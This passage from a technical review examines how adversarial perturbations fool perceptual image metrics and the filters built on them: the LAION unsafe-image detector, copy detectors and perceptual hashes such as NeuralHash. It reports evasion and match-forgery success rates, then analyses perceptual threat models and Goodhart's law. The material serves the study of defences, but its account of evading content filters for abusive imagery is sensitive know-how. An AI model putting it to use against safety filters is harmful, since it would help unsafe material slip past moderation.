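| R-CLIP-F | 92.2 | 75.0 | 6.4 | 18.6 |
| R-CLIP-T, tuned on NIGHTS | 80.0 | 65.6 | 29.6 | 4.8 |

The DreamSim row adds to the evidence that attacks can make metrics miss differences between images. An explicit image passes as neutral only if DreamSim places it closer to some harmless picture than to any of the 500 explicit ones, and the attack achieved this for 84% of the images. The distances may still be large in absolute terms, but DreamSim ranks them in the wrong order.

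Noise of 8/255 is sometimes visible, which weakened the evidence from 2AFC tests at that limit. Visibility matters less for content filters, because slight noise doesn't change whether a picture is explicit.

R-CLIP-F catches more attacked images than any other metric in the table, but the best choice depends on whether a person reviews the images in the buffer. With review, the tuned R-CLIP-T lets through only 4.8%, about a quarter of R-CLIP-F's figure. It also creates more work and makes more mistakes on ordinary uploads, putting 19.8% of unattacked neutral images in the buffer or the explicit class, compared with 11.4% for R-CLIP-F. R-LPIPS is a poor filter even without an attack, since it labels only 40.2% of neutral images correctly.

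An attacker can also try to get harmless images blocked. The same kind of attack made the DreamSim filter label 96.0% of neutral images explicit and made the R-CLIP-F filter label 34.2% explicit.

### The LAION detector

Croce and colleagues also attacked LAION's detector of unsafe images, a small classifier trained on 240,000 examples and built on top of a CLIP network. LAION released a cleaned version of LAION-5B, a very large public collection of captioned web images, after links to child sexual abuse material were found in it. The detector helped to remove 176 million entries, about 3% of the total. Someone who could fool it might get unsafe images into a later version of the dataset.

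In this test, the attacker knows the CLIP network but not the small classifier. The nearest-neighbour filters have no buffer class here. The figures are percentages of correct labels, again with a limit of 8/255.

| Detector | Safe, no attack | Unsafe, no attack | Safe, attacked | Unsafe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 13.1 | 28.2 |
| CLIP, nearest neighbour | 95.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
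| R-CLIP-F, nearest neighbour | 92.2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| LAION detector and R-CLIP-F together | 89.6 | 99.8 | 9.3 | 91.0 |

The combined detector rejects an image if either part labels it unsafe, so an unsafe image must fool both parts. Croce and colleagues attacked each part separately and counted an unsafe image as caught if at least one part withstood its attack. Fooling both parts with the same altered image is at least as hard as fooling each with a different one. The combined detector would therefore catch at least 91.0% of unsafe images under attack, provided that the separate attacks were as strong as possible.

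An attacker who also has the small classifier reduces the LAION detector's accuracy to 0%. The lower limit for the combination then falls to 82.8%, the figure for R-CLIP-F alone. That figure assumes the attacker hasn't seen the reference images.

The combination also rejects 10.4% of ordinary safe images, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector alone. Croce and colleagues think this is probably acceptable when filtering a training dataset, given the harm unsafe images can do, and describe the experiment as more of a proof of concept. It might be less acceptable to a service that blocks its users' photographs. Combining detectors also makes it easier to attack the filter by getting harmless images rejected, because the attacker has to fool only one detector.

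Another test used the filter to find pictures of guns in ImageNet, with 1,000 photographs from Flickr as references. Under attack, DreamSim's detection rate fell from 98.2% to 19.5%, while R-CLIP-F's fell only from 98.0% to 92.4%. The test probably overstates R-CLIP-F's robustness, because its adversarial training used ImageNet photographs. Tuning R-CLIP-F on NIGHTS had made it more robust in the 2AFC test, but the tuned version detected only 68.4% of the attacked gun images, so a good 2AFC score under attack does not guarantee a good filter.

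### Image search

Someone who has copied a photograph without permission may want to stop a search engine from finding the original. The attacker only needs to move the copy's features away from the original's, in any direction, and doesn't need to know which images are in the search engine's collection.

Croce and colleagues tested this on two sets of landmark photographs, one of about 5,000 images from Oxford and one of about 6,300 from Paris, with 70 queries each. The score is mean average precision, which reaches 100 when, for every query, all photographs of the right landmark rank above all other images. The attack could change each colour value by up to 4/255.

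| Metric | Oxford, no attack | Oxford, attacked | Paris, no attack | Paris, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 44.5 | 0.8 | 69.4 | 3.2 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | 44.7 | 0.9 | 74.6 | 2.4 |
| LipSim, before tuning | 14.7 | 6.4 | 30.6 | 19.2 |
| R-CLIP-F | 42.2 | 33.4 | 64.1 | 58.6 |

R-CLIP-F is slightly less accurate than DreamSim and keeps most of its accuracy under attack. Croce et al. and Ghazanfari et al. also show searches of everyday photographs in which DreamSim's top result changes to an unrelated picture, but neither team reports a failure rate for these searches.

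Finding a different photograph of the same building is harder than finding a copy of the same file, because a copy starts out much closer to its original. An attacker therefore has to move a copy's features further to hide it. The results on landmark images may overstate how vulnerable copy detection is, so copy detection needs separate tests.

### Copy detection

LPIPS is a poor copy detector even without an attacker, because it compares two images position by position. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) applied ordinary edits to one training image and measured its LPIPS distance from a generated picture that reproduced it. The distance rose to 0.416 after speckle noise and 0.563 after a 30-degree rotation.

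Models trained to detect copies tolerate such edits better. One of them, SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), converts images into vectors that can be compared, and anyone can download it. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, used SSCD to remove 5.22 million near-duplicates that a simpler check had missed. SSCD makes some errors even without an attack. It gave a similarity of 0.91 to two pictures with the same portrait but different quotations, although matches above 0.75 were generally near-duplicates.

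Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, attacked SSCD and several general-purpose networks. They used true pairs, each made of an image and a heavily edited copy, and pairs of unrelated images. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a random true pair scores as more similar than a random unrelated pair. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the attack lowered SSCD's score from 0.986 to 0.057. Chance is 0.5, so the attack nearly reversed the ranking. The 0.057 figure combines the effects of pushing true pairs apart and pulling unrelated pairs together, though someone hiding a stolen picture would only need to do the first.

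DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, resisted this attack noticeably better. Fairoze and colleagues saw a weak tendency for more accurate models to be more robust, and they hope that models closer to human vision will resist attacks without special training. Results for perceptual metrics give little support to that hope. DreamSim beats each of the models it combines on NIGHTS, but it is easier to attack than two of them. DINOv2 scored 0.0% on NIGHTS when Croce and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps of APGD at the same limit. The earlier attack used only 20 steps, and Fairoze and colleagues expected attacks designed for a specific model to do better.

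*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (October 2026) is a benchmark that separates the two attacks. It tests systems that store a fingerprint of each registered image so that a copy stripped of its metadata can still be traced to its record of origin. With white-box access, an attacker could make registered images evade matching by every learned fingerprint tested, including those from DINOv2 and SSCD.

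Forging a match is harder, because an unrelated image has to become the best match for one particular registered image. With changes of up to four brightness levels, the attack still succeeded for 60% of images against SSCD and 87% against ISC21, another copy-detection model. At eight levels, the rates rose to 97% and 100%. Missing these differences is serious because the system would attach one picture's history to another. The benchmark used 100 registered images per setting, so the 60% could be off by several points, but forging would still often succeed.

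The copy-detection models were the easiest to forge matches against, although they were the most robust to ordinary edits. The benchmark paper attributes this to similarity scores that change smoothly with the pixels. This smoothness keeps a cropped or recompressed copy close to its original but also gives an optimizer a reliable gradient.

### Perceptual hashes and access to the model

Large services often match images by their perceptual hashes, which need little storage. An attacker's success depends heavily on access to the hashing model. *Double Down on Defense* tested attacks on eight learned hashes, aiming to make known images escape detection. The attacks succeeded in 98.6% of cases on average with white-box access and 20.6% without it.

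Its defence combines randomized smoothing with a small, invisible change that the owner makes to an image before publishing it, to keep later copies well inside the matching range. Together they cut the success rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. Stronger attacks have broken other randomized defences, so the true rates could be higher. The change must also be made before publication, so it cannot be used for harmful material already in circulation.

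*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) tested three hashes built for real services, using only their outputs and at most 5,000 queries per image. Apple's NeuralHash uses a learned network, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are hand-designed. The best attack evaded PhotoDNA for 92% of 100 images, NeuralHash for 28% and PDQ for 1%. No attack gave an image a chosen hash.

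Madden and colleagues conclude that the three hashes are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the PhotoDNA result. They also count an evasion only if more than 30% of the hash bits change. Ordinary edits often change fewer than 10%, so a service could set its matching threshold well below 30%, and an attacker would then need to change fewer bits. The failure to produce chosen hashes is better evidence that hiding a model helps prevent forged matches, at least when a service limits the number of queries.

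Apple designed NeuralHash in 2021 to run on users' own devices and recognize known images of child sexual abuse. Fairoze and colleagues recount that attacks producing false matches appeared quickly because the model was on those devices. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found that an attacker who used gradients could evade NeuralHash with minor changes to an image. It also warned that forged matches could be used to frame or monitor innocent people, and suggested a second check on a server, using a hash that attackers can't obtain. These attacks defeated a real company's model, but they were demonstrations by researchers, not recorded cases of someone being framed.

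### Metrics as training losses

When a metric serves as a training loss, its uneven sensitivity affects which errors the network corrects. Let $v$ be the error that remains in a restored image. If it is small, the distance from the correct image is about $\|Jv\|_2^2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the metric's features, and the gradient with respect to the error is

$$\nabla_v\|Jv\|_2^2=2J^\top Jv.$$

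The gradient that corrects an error is thus proportional to the square of the metric's sensitivity to that error. In the earlier example of an image with two colour values and $J=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$, the gradient is $(200v_1,\,0.02v_2)$. It is 10,000 times as large for an error in the first value as for an equal error in the second, even if people see both equally well.

Many restoration networks train on both a perceptual distance and a pixel error. Adding $\|v\|_2^2$ to the loss changes the gradient to $(202v_1,\,2.02v_2)$, which reduces the ratio of the coefficients to 100. Real training adjusts the network's parameters instead of the pixels, so these numbers only illustrate why a pixel term can help.

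Uneven correction may help explain why Kettunen and colleagues sometimes got strange solutions when they trained restoration networks with plain LPIPS instead of E-LPIPS, for instance in networks that enlarge their internal grids with transposed convolutions. On average, the difference between the two losses was small. Kettunen and colleagues link these failures to the weaknesses their attacks exposed, but describe them as minor practical problems that arise without extra regularization.

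Visible flaws also appear in ordinary use. *Enhancing Perceptual Loss with Adversarial Feature Matching for Super-Resolution* (2020) reports unwanted patterns in photographs enlarged by networks trained with a loss based on classifier features. It attributes the patterns to the classifier having been trained to recognize objects rather than judge fine detail. To address this, it adds a second loss from a network trained to tell real photographs from enlarged ones.

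Switching to a robust backbone may make a perceptual loss worse. In *Evaluating Robust Perceptual Losses for Image Reconstruction*, Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2022) found that losses based on adversarially trained networks tended to produce more artefacts when enlarging images. They had expected these networks to make better losses because they would match human perception more closely.

This is consistent with the higher NIGHTS scores of robust CLIP networks, because enlarging a photograph depends more on fine detail than on layout and content. A loss whose backbone responds only weakly to faint patterns may do little to train a restoration network to remove them. Uelwer and colleagues could not measure how large the effect was, because they found no reliable metric for the artefacts.

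## What a foolable metric means for threat models bounded by perceptual distance

Researchers also use perceptual metrics to define what counts as an attack on an image classifier. Under such a definition, a classifier is robust if no image within a chosen perceptual distance of the original changes its answer. Errors in the metric therefore distort the claim of robustness, and correcting one kind of error can make another worse. A metric that misses visible differences can make the classifier seem less robust than it is, because images that look different from the original count as attacks, while a metric that reports false differences can make it seem more robust by excluding images that look the same.

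### The ideal set and LPIPS as its stand-in

Laidlaw and colleagues first define an ideal distance $d^*(x,\tilde{x})$, which measures how different two images look to people, and a threshold $\varepsilon^*$, below which people can't tell them apart. The threshold may vary from image to image. Under the perceptual threat model, an attacker can use any image $\tilde{x}$ with $d^*(x,\tilde{x})\le\varepsilon^*$. This model is narrower than the unrestricted threat model, which covers any image that people and the classifier label differently. For example, a visible sticker that fools a classifier falls only under the unrestricted model.

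Nobody can compute $d^*$, so LPIPS takes its place. The neural perceptual threat model allows every image that satisfies

$$d(x,\tilde{x})=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x})\|_2\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\phi$ stacks the normalized features of all the compared layers, without channel weights. The usual limit is 0.5 with AlexNet features. These features are never negative and have length one at each position, so the squared difference at a position is at most 2. AlexNet contributes five layers, and the distance therefore can't exceed $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. A limit of 0.5 is about a sixth of the largest possible distance.

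The two LPIPS-bounded attacks, PPGD (which uses projected steps) and LPA (which uses a penalty), are designed to increase the margin loss $\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$, where $z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class. The loss is positive when the classifier is wrong.

An attack can move an image back inside an L-infinity limit by clipping pixel values. The set of images within an LPIPS limit has an irregular shape, so the PPGD attack has to approximate this step. On ImageNet-100, one classifier was 28.7% accurate against PPGD with an approximation based on Newton's method, and 45.2% accurate when PPGD moved images straight back towards the original. Robust accuracy measured under an LPIPS limit can therefore be too high because of how the attack approximates this step.

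### Training against LPIPS-bounded attacks

Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, trains a classifier $f$ on the worst images that an LPIPS-bounded attack can find:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{d(x,\tilde{x})\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(f(\tilde{x}),y)\Bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The full LPA is too slow to run at every training step, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster variant. It raises the penalty weight from about 1 to 10 during a single run and shrinks the steps as it goes. It may leave an image slightly outside the limit, which is acceptable for training but not for testing.

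One version of PAT measures distance with a fixed AlexNet. The other uses the features of the classifier being trained, so the set of allowed perturbations changes as the classifier learns.

The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-100. The five attacks from L-infinity to ReColorAdv use the medium limits from the viewer study, and "all five" is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every one of them. The last column gives accuracy under LPA with an AlexNet limit of 0.5. For comparison, a classifier with ordinary training is 89.1% accurate without an attack but at most 2.4% under any of these attacks.

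| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | stAdv | ReColorAdv | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Random mix of the five | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
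| PAT, own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

PAT with its own features reaches 32.5% against all five attacks together, although it trained on none of them. The best alternative, training on L2 attacks, reaches 12.3%. L2 training does slightly better than this version of PAT against L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks. PAT's advantage comes from the warping and recolouring attacks, which can change many pixel values a lot without much changing how the picture looks.

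This is good evidence for PAT because none of the five attacks' limits involves LPIPS. An error in LPIPS may have made the training less effective, but it can't have inflated the 32.5%.

The comparison on ImageNet-100 left out two stronger alternatives. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a classifier on whichever of four attacks did the most damage. It scored 21.4% against all four, compared with 21.9% for PAT with its own features and 27.8% for PAT with AlexNet features. But the AlexNet version was less accurate on unaltered images than the classifier trained on the four attacks, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%. PAT's advantage is thus much smaller over training on the right attacks than over training on a single wrong one, though a defender often doesn't know the right attacks in advance.

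Training on larger changes of a single kind does not replace PAT. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the limit in stAdv training on CIFAR-10, accuracy against stAdv rose from 53.9% to 76.1%, higher than with either version of PAT. Accuracy against all four attacks was still only 0.2%. PAT seems to benefit from the variety of changes that an LPIPS limit allows.

PAT does badly under its own threat model, where LPA reduces the accuracy of its best ImageNet-100 classifier to 2.4%. PAT-trained classifiers resist several familiar attacks better than other classifiers do, but none so far resists most LPIPS-bounded attacks.

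### The R-LPIPS challenge

In the R-LPIPS paper, Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked PAT classifiers on CIFAR-10. They kept both attack methods and the distance limit of 0.5 but measured distance with R-LPIPS, their version of LPIPS with adversarially trained channel weights. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | PPGD, LPIPS limit | PPGD, R-LPIPS limit | LPA, LPIPS limit | LPA, R-LPIPS limit |
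|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, own features | 13.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 26.6 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks based on R-LPIPS can easily break the defence. That conclusion would follow if a limit of 0.5 allowed the same amount of visible change under both metrics, which is doubtful for several reasons.

The two distances may not have the same form. The R-LPIPS paper defines its metric with channel weights and a squared distance, but its formula for the attack has no square. Laidlaw and colleagues used neither weights nor a square. If the R-LPIPS attack limited the squared distance to 0.5, the unsquared distance could reach $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$, so small changes could be about 41% larger than if the unsquared distance were limited to 0.5.

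The weights could matter much more, because R-LPIPS training doesn't fix the scale of the distance. If every channel weight were 0.1, for example, the largest possible unsquared distance would be about 0.32. A limit of 0.5 would then let the attacker replace the photograph with any other picture.

R-LPIPS seems to have a smaller scale, since its distances stayed far below 0.5 even under direct attacks of up to 13 brightness levels. A limit of 0.5 therefore seems to allow nearly every change of that size. PAT with AlexNet features is only 28.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8 levels. An attacker allowed 13 levels, along with many other kinds of change, should reduce that accuracy further, regardless of any faults in LPIPS. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than ImageNet photographs, so the distances may not carry over exactly from one dataset to the other.

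Ghazanfari and colleagues call the changes in their attacked images invisible, but this is their own judgment of a few examples, not the result of a viewer study. The accuracy figures show that a PAT classifier misclassifies many images within an R-LPIPS distance of 0.5 from the originals, but they don't show that these images are harder to tell from the originals than images within an LPIPS distance of 0.5.

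### Comparing two metrics at equal visibility

Laidlaw and colleagues had already met the problem of scale. AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as distances from ResNet-50, the network behind their classifiers. They therefore used a limit of 0.25 when ResNet-50 measured the distance and 0.5 when AlexNet did. Matching the average scale is a start, but two metrics with the same average can still allow changes of very different visibility once an attack has exploited each one. A fair comparison would have to match the attacked images themselves:

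1. Write both distances in the same form, with the same use of squares, weights and image size.
2. Attack the same classifier under each metric at several limits, with the same attack and the same number of steps.
3. Mix the results with pairs of identical images, and ask viewers whether each pair is the same or different.
4. Compare the classifier's accuracy under the two metrics at limits where viewers answer "different" equally often.

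Step 3 needs a separate count for each attack because, at the same LPIPS limit, viewers noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's.

An easier check would be to measure the ordinary LPIPS distance of each image that fooled PAT under the R-LPIPS limit. If the distance is below 0.5, the image was already within the original limit and the original attack failed to find it. If the distance is above 0.5 and viewers can't see the change, LPIPS wrongly excluded an image that an attacker could use. If it is above 0.5 and viewers can see the change, the lower accuracy comes from a looser limit. The published results don't separate these cases, and only the second would support the claim that PAT's threat model leaves out invisible changes.

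### What each error does to a robustness claim

Let $A^*$ be the set of invisible changes to an image and $A$ the set that LPIPS allows. Let $R(A)$ be the share of images on which a classifier withstands every change in $A$. Adding changes to a set can only lower this share, so

$$A^*\subseteq A\;\Rightarrow\;R(A)\le R(A^*),\qquad A\subseteq A^*\;\Rightarrow\;R(A)\ge R(A^*).$$

If the metric had no false differences at the chosen limit, $A$ would contain every invisible change, and the measured robustness would be a lower bound on robustness to invisible changes. If it had no missed differences at that limit, $A$ would contain only invisible changes, so every failure found there would be real, but failures outside $A$ could go unnoticed. LPIPS makes both errors, so neither guarantee holds.

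Suppose that a classifier withstands everything in $A$ for 30 images out of 100. For 10 of these, an invisible change outside $A$ would fool it. For 20 of the other 70, only visible changes fool it. Its true robustness to invisible changes is then $30-10+20=40\%$. The measured 30% is an underestimate, but an invisible change would still fool the classifier on a third of the images counted as robust.

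When the metric misses a visible difference, $A$ includes visibly changed images. A classifier's failure on such an image doesn't count under the perceptual threat model, but it does under the unrestricted model if people still give the image its old label. If the change has turned the picture into something else, the classifier's new answer may be correct. Kettunen and colleagues' missed-difference attack shows that LPIPS limits can admit such images. A defender who trains on them teaches the classifier to give the old label to a picture of something new.

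False differences leave invisible changes out of $A$. This error is more dangerous for a security claim because a test limited to $A$ never includes those changes. On CIFAR-10, both versions of PAT are about 30% accurate under L-infinity changes of 8 levels, compared with 49.0% for a classifier trained on such changes. The gap could arise because LPIPS left some of these changes out of PAT's training, or because classifiers that train on a wider range of attacks often lose some accuracy on each one. The LPIPS distances of the images that fooled PAT would help distinguish between these explanations.

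Changing the limit $\varepsilon$ doesn't remove both errors. Raising it adds more of the invisible changes to $A$, but also more of the visible ones.

### Goodhart's law and who is optimizing

Goodhart's law comes from an observation by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a "regulator" who has a goal but can act only on a proxy for it. For a perceptual threat model, the regulator is the researcher who sets the limit. The goal is to allow only invisible changes, and the proxy is the LPIPS distance. They distinguish four ways in which optimization breaks the link between the two:

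- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing a high value of the proxy also selects for a high error. If goal and error are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out, a case that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point above average on the goal.
- **Extremal.** Optimization reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship, and the relationship no longer holds there.
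- **Causal.** The regulator's own intervention changes how the proxy relates to the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the scores without adding any learning.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different goals, who knows which proxy the regulator uses, exploits it.

An attacker who works under an LPIPS limit fits the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. To make the classifier fail within that limit, the attacker does best to move the image furthest in directions to which LPIPS responds weakly, which exploits the differences that the metric undercounts. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that an adversary can also work through the other variants. Here the attack also pushes images far from anything in LPIPS's training data, which is an extremal effect.

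Definitions of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law differ. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models that optimize a learned score, limits the term to cases where the model actively manipulates the score, and describes its own models as too weak to do so. Under that definition, the adversary is the person who runs PGD, and PGD is only a tool.

A defender who trains with PAT runs the same kind of search but has no opponent. The extremal variant of Goodhart's law fits this case best, specifically the form Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. In this form, a learned relationship is roughly right only in the region where people observed it. Zhang and colleagues tested LPIPS on edited and processed images, and PAT's inner search leaves that region. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with the difference between interpolation and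 extrapolation, and describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one. The regressional variant appears when a defender trains many classifiers and keeps the one with the best robust accuracy under LPIPS, because part of the winner's lead will come from matching the metric's errors by chance.

The causal variant becomes possible when a classifier's own features define the limit, because training the classifier also changes the distance metric. If the features came to respond twice as strongly to every small change, the same limit would allow changes only half as large, and the classifier would look more robust without having improved.

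There is also a circularity in the limit itself. A ResNet-50 computes its class scores from the last block of features, and the distance includes that block. A limit on how far these features may turn also restricts how much the scores can change. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested a PAT classifier with LPA, the choice of network for the limit made a large difference:

| Network that measures the distance | Limit | Accuracy under LPA (%) |
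|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 0.25 | 39.6 to 53.8 |
| AlexNet | 0.5 | 2.4 to 4.2 |

The ranges cover the two ways of moving an image back inside the limit. A researcher who reported only the self-measured result would make the classifier look at least nine times as robust. Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet for every classifier in their main tests, so that the limit doesn't vary with the classifier under test. On ImageNet-100, the self-measured version of PAT did better than the AlexNet version against the five attacks with their own limits, which also suggests that training didn't succeed mainly by shrinking the allowed set.

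The harm from heavily optimizing a proxy depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails favour the strong form. A high average correlation between LPIPS and viewers' answers gives little information about that tail. Measuring it would require viewers' judgments of many images on which LPIPS is likely to be badly wrong.

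### Whether a flawed perceptual limit is still useful

Every practical limit only approximates human vision, and pixel limits do so poorly. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows four changes to a photograph of a rose hip, all with the same L-infinity size of 240 levels. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave the fruit recognizable, while the fourth change turns the photograph into a picture of another class. Any L-infinity limit that allows the three harmless changes also allows the fourth. An LPIPS limit could make far fewer such errors and still fail badly in the worst case. PAT's results against warping and recolouring suggest that the wider set of changes allowed by an LPIPS limit is useful in practice.

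The objection to a perceptual limit is that it defines robustness partly by the errors of a particular network. The same classifier can have a robust accuracy of 2.4% or 53.8% depending on which network measures the distance, and a new release of the metric would change that accuracy even if the classifier stayed the same. Muthukumar and colleagues reject neural distances as a solution to the problems of pixel limits, partly because attackers can fool every such distance. An L-infinity limit is also an inaccurate measure of visibility, but its errors are easy to state and stay the same across experiments.

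The two arguments concern different uses of the distance limit, and LPIPS is easier to defend as a training tool than as the sole definition of robustness. A defender can train a classifier under LPIPS and then test it with other attacks, as in the test with five attacks. This only requires LPIPS to supply useful training images. A claim that the classifier resists all invisible changes requires the limit to include the right images, so the known errors of LPIPS directly undermine that claim.

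### Joint limits and hardened metrics

A researcher can combine a perceptual limit with a pixel limit in two ways, which correct opposite errors. Requiring an image to satisfy both limits removes visible changes that LPIPS wrongly allows, if they require large pixel changes, but it also removes harmless changes such as a one-pixel shift of a striped image. Accepting an image that satisfies either limit restores faint noise that LPIPS wrongly excludes, but it keeps all the visible changes that LPIPS wrongly allows. A researcher who wants every reported failure to be real should require both limits, while one who wants to miss as few invisible attacks as possible should accept either.

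Laidlaw and colleagues' score against all five attacks follows the second approach, because a classifier gets credit for an image only if it withstands every attack. Adding LPA as a sixth attack would lower the best score from 32.5% to at most 2.4%, although some of LPA's successes involve changes that viewers noticed.

A hardened metric could reduce false differences without a separate pixel limit. LipSim even gives a guarantee. Its distance between an image and a copy with an added change $\delta$ is at most $\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2$, so a LipSim limit of $\varepsilon$ allows every change with

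$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

A LipSim distance limit of 0.1, for example, includes every change with an L2 norm up to about 0.45, so no attack can make LipSim wrongly exclude noise that small. The guarantee doesn't stop visible changes from falling within the limit.

The R-LPIPS experiment shows the risk of using a metric that barely responds to noise. Such a metric will allow noise that people can see unless the researcher also lowers the distance limit. The robust CLIP metrics would be better candidates, given their results on NIGHTS, but nobody appears to have tested with human viewers how well they limit classifier attacks.

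### Checking the results with people

People can check an attack's outputs for visible changes after the optimizer has finished. Laidlaw and colleagues used about 133 image pairs per attack and strength. If viewers could see no difference in any of 133 randomly chosen pairs, the share of visible changes among that attack's outputs would probably be below $3/133$, or 2.3%. Another attack under the same limit could still produce visible changes, so each new attack needs its own check. Checking outputs also can't reveal invisible changes that the limit excluded, because the attack never produces them.

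A 2021 contest used LPIPS first and people afterwards. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe how about a hundred teams altered ImageNet pictures to fool classifiers they had no access to. In the two opening stages, a program multiplied three scores, one for the share of successful attacks, one for how natural the images looked as a set, and one for LPIPS. If $c$ is the LPIPS distance, with values below 0.2 raised to 0.2 and values above 0.7 lowered to 0.7, the LPIPS score was

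$$\sqrt{1-2(c-0.2)}.$$

Teams lost no points for an LPIPS distance of up to 0.2, and a distance of 0.45 gave a score of 0.71.

In the final, human annotators scored each successful image. Five voted on whether it still showed the same thing, and five rated its quality. An image scored zero if its meaning had changed. The table gives the results of the top five teams.

| Team | Machine score, stage 1 | Machine score, stage 2 | Final score from people |
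|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 81.98 | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 42.40 | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 84.69 | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 87.80 | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 71.17 | 56.37 | 1,805 |

Of the five teams, the one with the lowest machine score in stage 1 finished second, and the one with the highest finished fourth. A flawed machine score could explain this, but so could the different images and new classifiers in stage 2. The table also covers only teams that did well in the final.

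GoodAdv may have come second because it fooled the classifiers more often, though Chen and colleagues attribute its rank to the good visual quality of its images. In the same paper, the winning team reports an average quality of 2.85 out of 5 for its successful images, compared with 2.3 for the runner-up. If the runner-up is GoodAdv, its final score of 2,114 implies that about 92% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 78% for the winner. If that success rate explains its rank, the result is no evidence that LPIPS misjudged its images. The contest shows that human scoring is feasible at up to 50,000 judgments per team, but it isn't a clean test of LPIPS.

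*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes the winning contest entry, which simply used an L-infinity limit chosen separately for each image. It tried limits of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 brightness levels in turn, crafting the attack on one group of classifiers and stopping once a separate group gave the correct class a probability below 1%. Many images needed only a small change, so a pixel limit that adapts to each image can produce better-looking attacks than a fixed one.

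Liu and colleagues used a separate group of classifiers to keep the attack from overfitting to the models it was crafted on. A held-out perceptual metric could similarly keep the attack from overfitting to the metric that limits its visibility. The attack would run under LPIPS, and another metric would check the results. Liu and colleagues did not hold out metrics, so their result supports this idea only by analogy. Ghildyal and Liu's transfer tests also support it, since noise made for LPIPS rarely fooled DISTS on larger images. The check loses its value if the attacker can optimize against both metrics, or if a researcher keeps adjusting the attack until it passes.

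### Limits that depend on direction

Muthukumar and colleagues replace the question of visibility with a different one, whether a change moves a picture towards another class. Their measure, Projected Displacement or PD, treats the direction from a photograph $x$ to any training image $\tilde{x}$ of another class as unsafe. If $u$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the PD value of a change $\delta$ is

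$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\;\frac{\max(\delta\cdot u,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}.$$

Suppose the other image is 100 units away. A change of 60 units straight towards it has a PD value of at least $60/50=1.2$. A change of the same size at right angles to that direction adds nothing for that image. Random noise is nearly at right angles to most unsafe directions, so even strong noise can have a low PD value.

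An exact version requires knowing the true class of every possible image. It divides by the distance to the nearest point along $u$ where the class changes. If $x+\delta$ belongs to another class, the class must change somewhere on the way there, so the value is at least 1, and any change with a value below 1 keeps its class. The practical version uses only training images, so it lacks this guarantee. Its factor of one half roughly allows for the class changing before the path reaches the other image.

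PD has a practical advantage over LPIPS and DreamSim. The changes allowed under a PD limit form a convex set with flat sides, so an attack can move an image back to the nearest allowed point as precisely as the researcher wants. With an LPIPS limit, PPGD's two methods for this step gave accuracies 16 points apart.

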